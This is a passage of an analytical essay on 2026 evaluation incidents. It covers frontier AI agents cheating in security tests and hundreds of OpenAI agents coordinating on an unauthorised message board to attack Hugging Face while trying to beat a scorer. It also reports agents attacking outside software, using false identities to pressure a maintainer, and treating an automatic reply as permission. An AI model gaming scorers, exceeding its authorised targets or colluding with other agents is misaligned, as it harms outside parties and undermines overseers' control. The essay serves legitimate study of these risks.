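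AISI studied cheating in its own security tests, where models have to find a hidden piece of text without leaving the part of the system they are allowed to attack. All five models it examined sometimes tried to cheat. The older GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rates were 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The true rates could be higher because the AI that checked for cheating may have missed some.

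AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend in cheating as models become more capable. It concludes that the details of training, including training meant to align the model, strongly influence how often a model cheats. This is good evidence against the claim that more capable models always cheat more. But it provides little information about how severe the cheating is, and a more capable model that cheats just as often can do more damage each time.

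Low rates of bad behaviour can also be misleading. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was obvious, because more serious problems would probably have shown up too. It said it might worry more if future models seemed to behave much better, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, but METR said their review didn't change its conclusions.

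### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious accident on record began with OpenAI's internal tests of hacking skill. In July 2026, the company launched tens of thousands of AI agents on tasks from ExploitGym, a set of security problems. Each agent was supposed to work alone and break into test software using one specified flaw. ExploitGym's developers hadn't meant to include impossible tasks, but they estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into this way.

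METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files to a shared, unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained access to private databases and files before Hugging Face shut them out.

The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many of them had impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to get a passing score. They had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but assumed that the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI had not set up any such check. According to METR, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had.

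This episode shows that an AI can be far from optimal and still cause an accident. Measured by regret, the agents did very badly, because they spent days trying to beat a check that didn't exist when they could have passed at once. They sometimes got in one another's way, and by 13 July they still had no general method of fooling the scorer. But they had enough skill and persistence to break into another company. Their mistake about the scorer made them more harmful, because it gave them a reason to keep going.

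The attack resembles the example of an AI that takes over extra computers to learn about boron chemistry. The agents had an ordinary aim, to pass a test, and sought access to other people's systems because it might help them do so. The aim also outlasted individual agents. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, which assigned work to hundreds of others. Limiting how long each agent runs may have little effect if agents can leave messages for their successors.

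However, the agents didn't behave like the self-interested agents in many arguments about power-seeking. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that could help the others. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. According to METR, they joined anyway because they expected the group's research to be useful and were inclined to help their peers. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to work together in some situations, which might explain this inclination.

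Most of OpenAI's agents never used the message board; about 6 per cent did, if OpenAI launched 20,000. But of the 533 agents that had been using it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined it. Once in contact, these agents were far from independent of one another.

METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and that about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the research model was comparable in scale to Sol and that the models were running with reduced safeguards. The similar scale suggests that how OpenAI trained the research model may have mattered more than its size. But METR couldn't run the research model, and its agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour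 arose in training.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They relied on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long records, and those agents made some mistakes. OpenAI could also remove information that wasn't public. These limits leave more doubt about the attacking agents' motives than about the attack itself. One investigator, writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot.

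### Two tests of going out of bounds

AISI had an accident of its own later that month. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person in charge. That person refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

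Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and Sol in one of its 35, or about 3 per cent. The other five models never went out of bounds in their 44 combined runs. These percentages are rough, partly because the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and it hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his weblog that the result was "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. Open access did make the attacks possible, but it doesn't explain why one model used it so much more often than the others.

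Mistakes in the instructions led some agents to believe that they couldn't succeed within the rules, but others broke the rules even when they had what they needed for the intended solution. However, no agent tried to break out of the secure test environment or attack AISI's own systems. The agents used forbidden means to pursue their assigned challenge, and AISI reports no sign that they had any other goal.

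AISI then built a simulation to see how often newer models would do something similar. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on outside software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the rules to clarify the permitted targets. The models may have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation.

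Each newer model did more damage, but this supports Yudkowsky less strongly than it seems to. A completed attack requires both an attempt and enough skill to succeed, so the rate of completed attacks, which matters most to the people under attack, can rise without any change in a model's inclination to attack. For example, if Sol had attempted the attack in 30 per cent of runs and succeeded in 21 per cent of those attempts, it would have completed the attack in 6.3 per cent of runs. If Astra had made just as many attempts and succeeded in 97 per cent of them, its rate would have been about 29 per cent. AISI does say that Astra engaged in unauthorised attack activities more often than the older models, so its inclination probably changed too.

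Astra was also the only one of the three models to ask for permission. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. Asking was better than what Sol did, but it gave little protection when no one was there to answer.

By contrast, Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as finding in its own tests that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also reports that Astra was much less likely than Sol to do something harmful and unwanted in realistic browsing and office tasks. The same model can therefore behave better in one setting and worse in another, and no single number measures how agent-like it is.

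### Did the tasks require agents, or did developers choose them?

Yudkowsky and Soares can argue that events have gone much as premise 3 predicted. The first AIs to do long, difficult work in changing conditions pursue goals persistently and work around obstacles, sometimes including the rules. Their developers didn't ask for the attack on Hugging Face or the false identities. Even if developers build agents first because agents sell better, as Gwern predicted, premise 3 still holds and the accidents will still happen.

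Ngo's side can reply that these systems became agents because developers trained them to be. Cheating varies widely between models of similar ability and doesn't rise steadily with capability, and a better prompt can sometimes remove most of it. Persistence also seems to depend on the kind of task. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the agents that kept trying to beat ExploitGym's scorer, but it gave up on promising ideas too early in the open-ended research project run by Kirgis and colleagues. A model with a general drive to overcome obstacles should have persisted in both.

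If hard tasks require agency, developers can reduce accident risk only by giving up those tasks or making agents safer. If developers chose agency for convenience or profit, they could build less agent-like systems and still solve many of the same problems, perhaps more slowly.

The record so far is inconclusive because no system without training as an agent has matched the strongest agents on the same hard tasks. The tests with safeguards switched off are a reasonable way to find out what a model will try to do, but they exaggerate how much harm it would do in ordinary use. Tests with impossible tasks show how a model reacts to a conflict between its score and the rules, but not how often it will face such a conflict.

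A better comparison would start with two copies of one base model. Developers would train the first to carry out long tasks by itself, and the second only to answer questions, prove theorems and predict the results of experiments, roughly as Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to. Training would continue until the two were equally good at some hard problem, with people carrying out the second model's suggestions if the problem required action. The developers would then give both models the same tools and the same mix of possible and impossible tasks in a closed simulation, and count how often each broke the rules.

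If the second model could never match the first at the hard problem, even with much more training and human help, that would support premise 2 or 3. If it matched the first and rarely broke the rules, Ngo would have the better explanation. If it matched the first and broke the rules just as often, the agent-like behaviour would seem to come with the skill, as Yudkowsky's red-car argument predicts. The hard problem would have to involve surprises in the real world, because Yudkowsky has conceded that mathematics might not require an agent.

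Researchers would need only about 40 runs of each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between Astra and Sol in AISI's simulation. But training a second model to the same level could cost as much as training the first, and a developer would gain little commercially from one that can't work by itself. Researchers could use smaller models, but these might not be able to solve any problem hard enough to test the claim.

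According to The Decoder, METR has suggested a cheaper way to investigate accidents. Researchers would remove particular parts of a model's training data and see how its behaviour changes. For the Hugging Face agents, they could remove the training in cooperation, or any tasks that rewarded cheating. If the rule-breaking disappeared while the model stayed just as good at hard problems, that part of training would be the likely cause. If the skill disappeared too, it would be much harder to separate from the rule-breaking.
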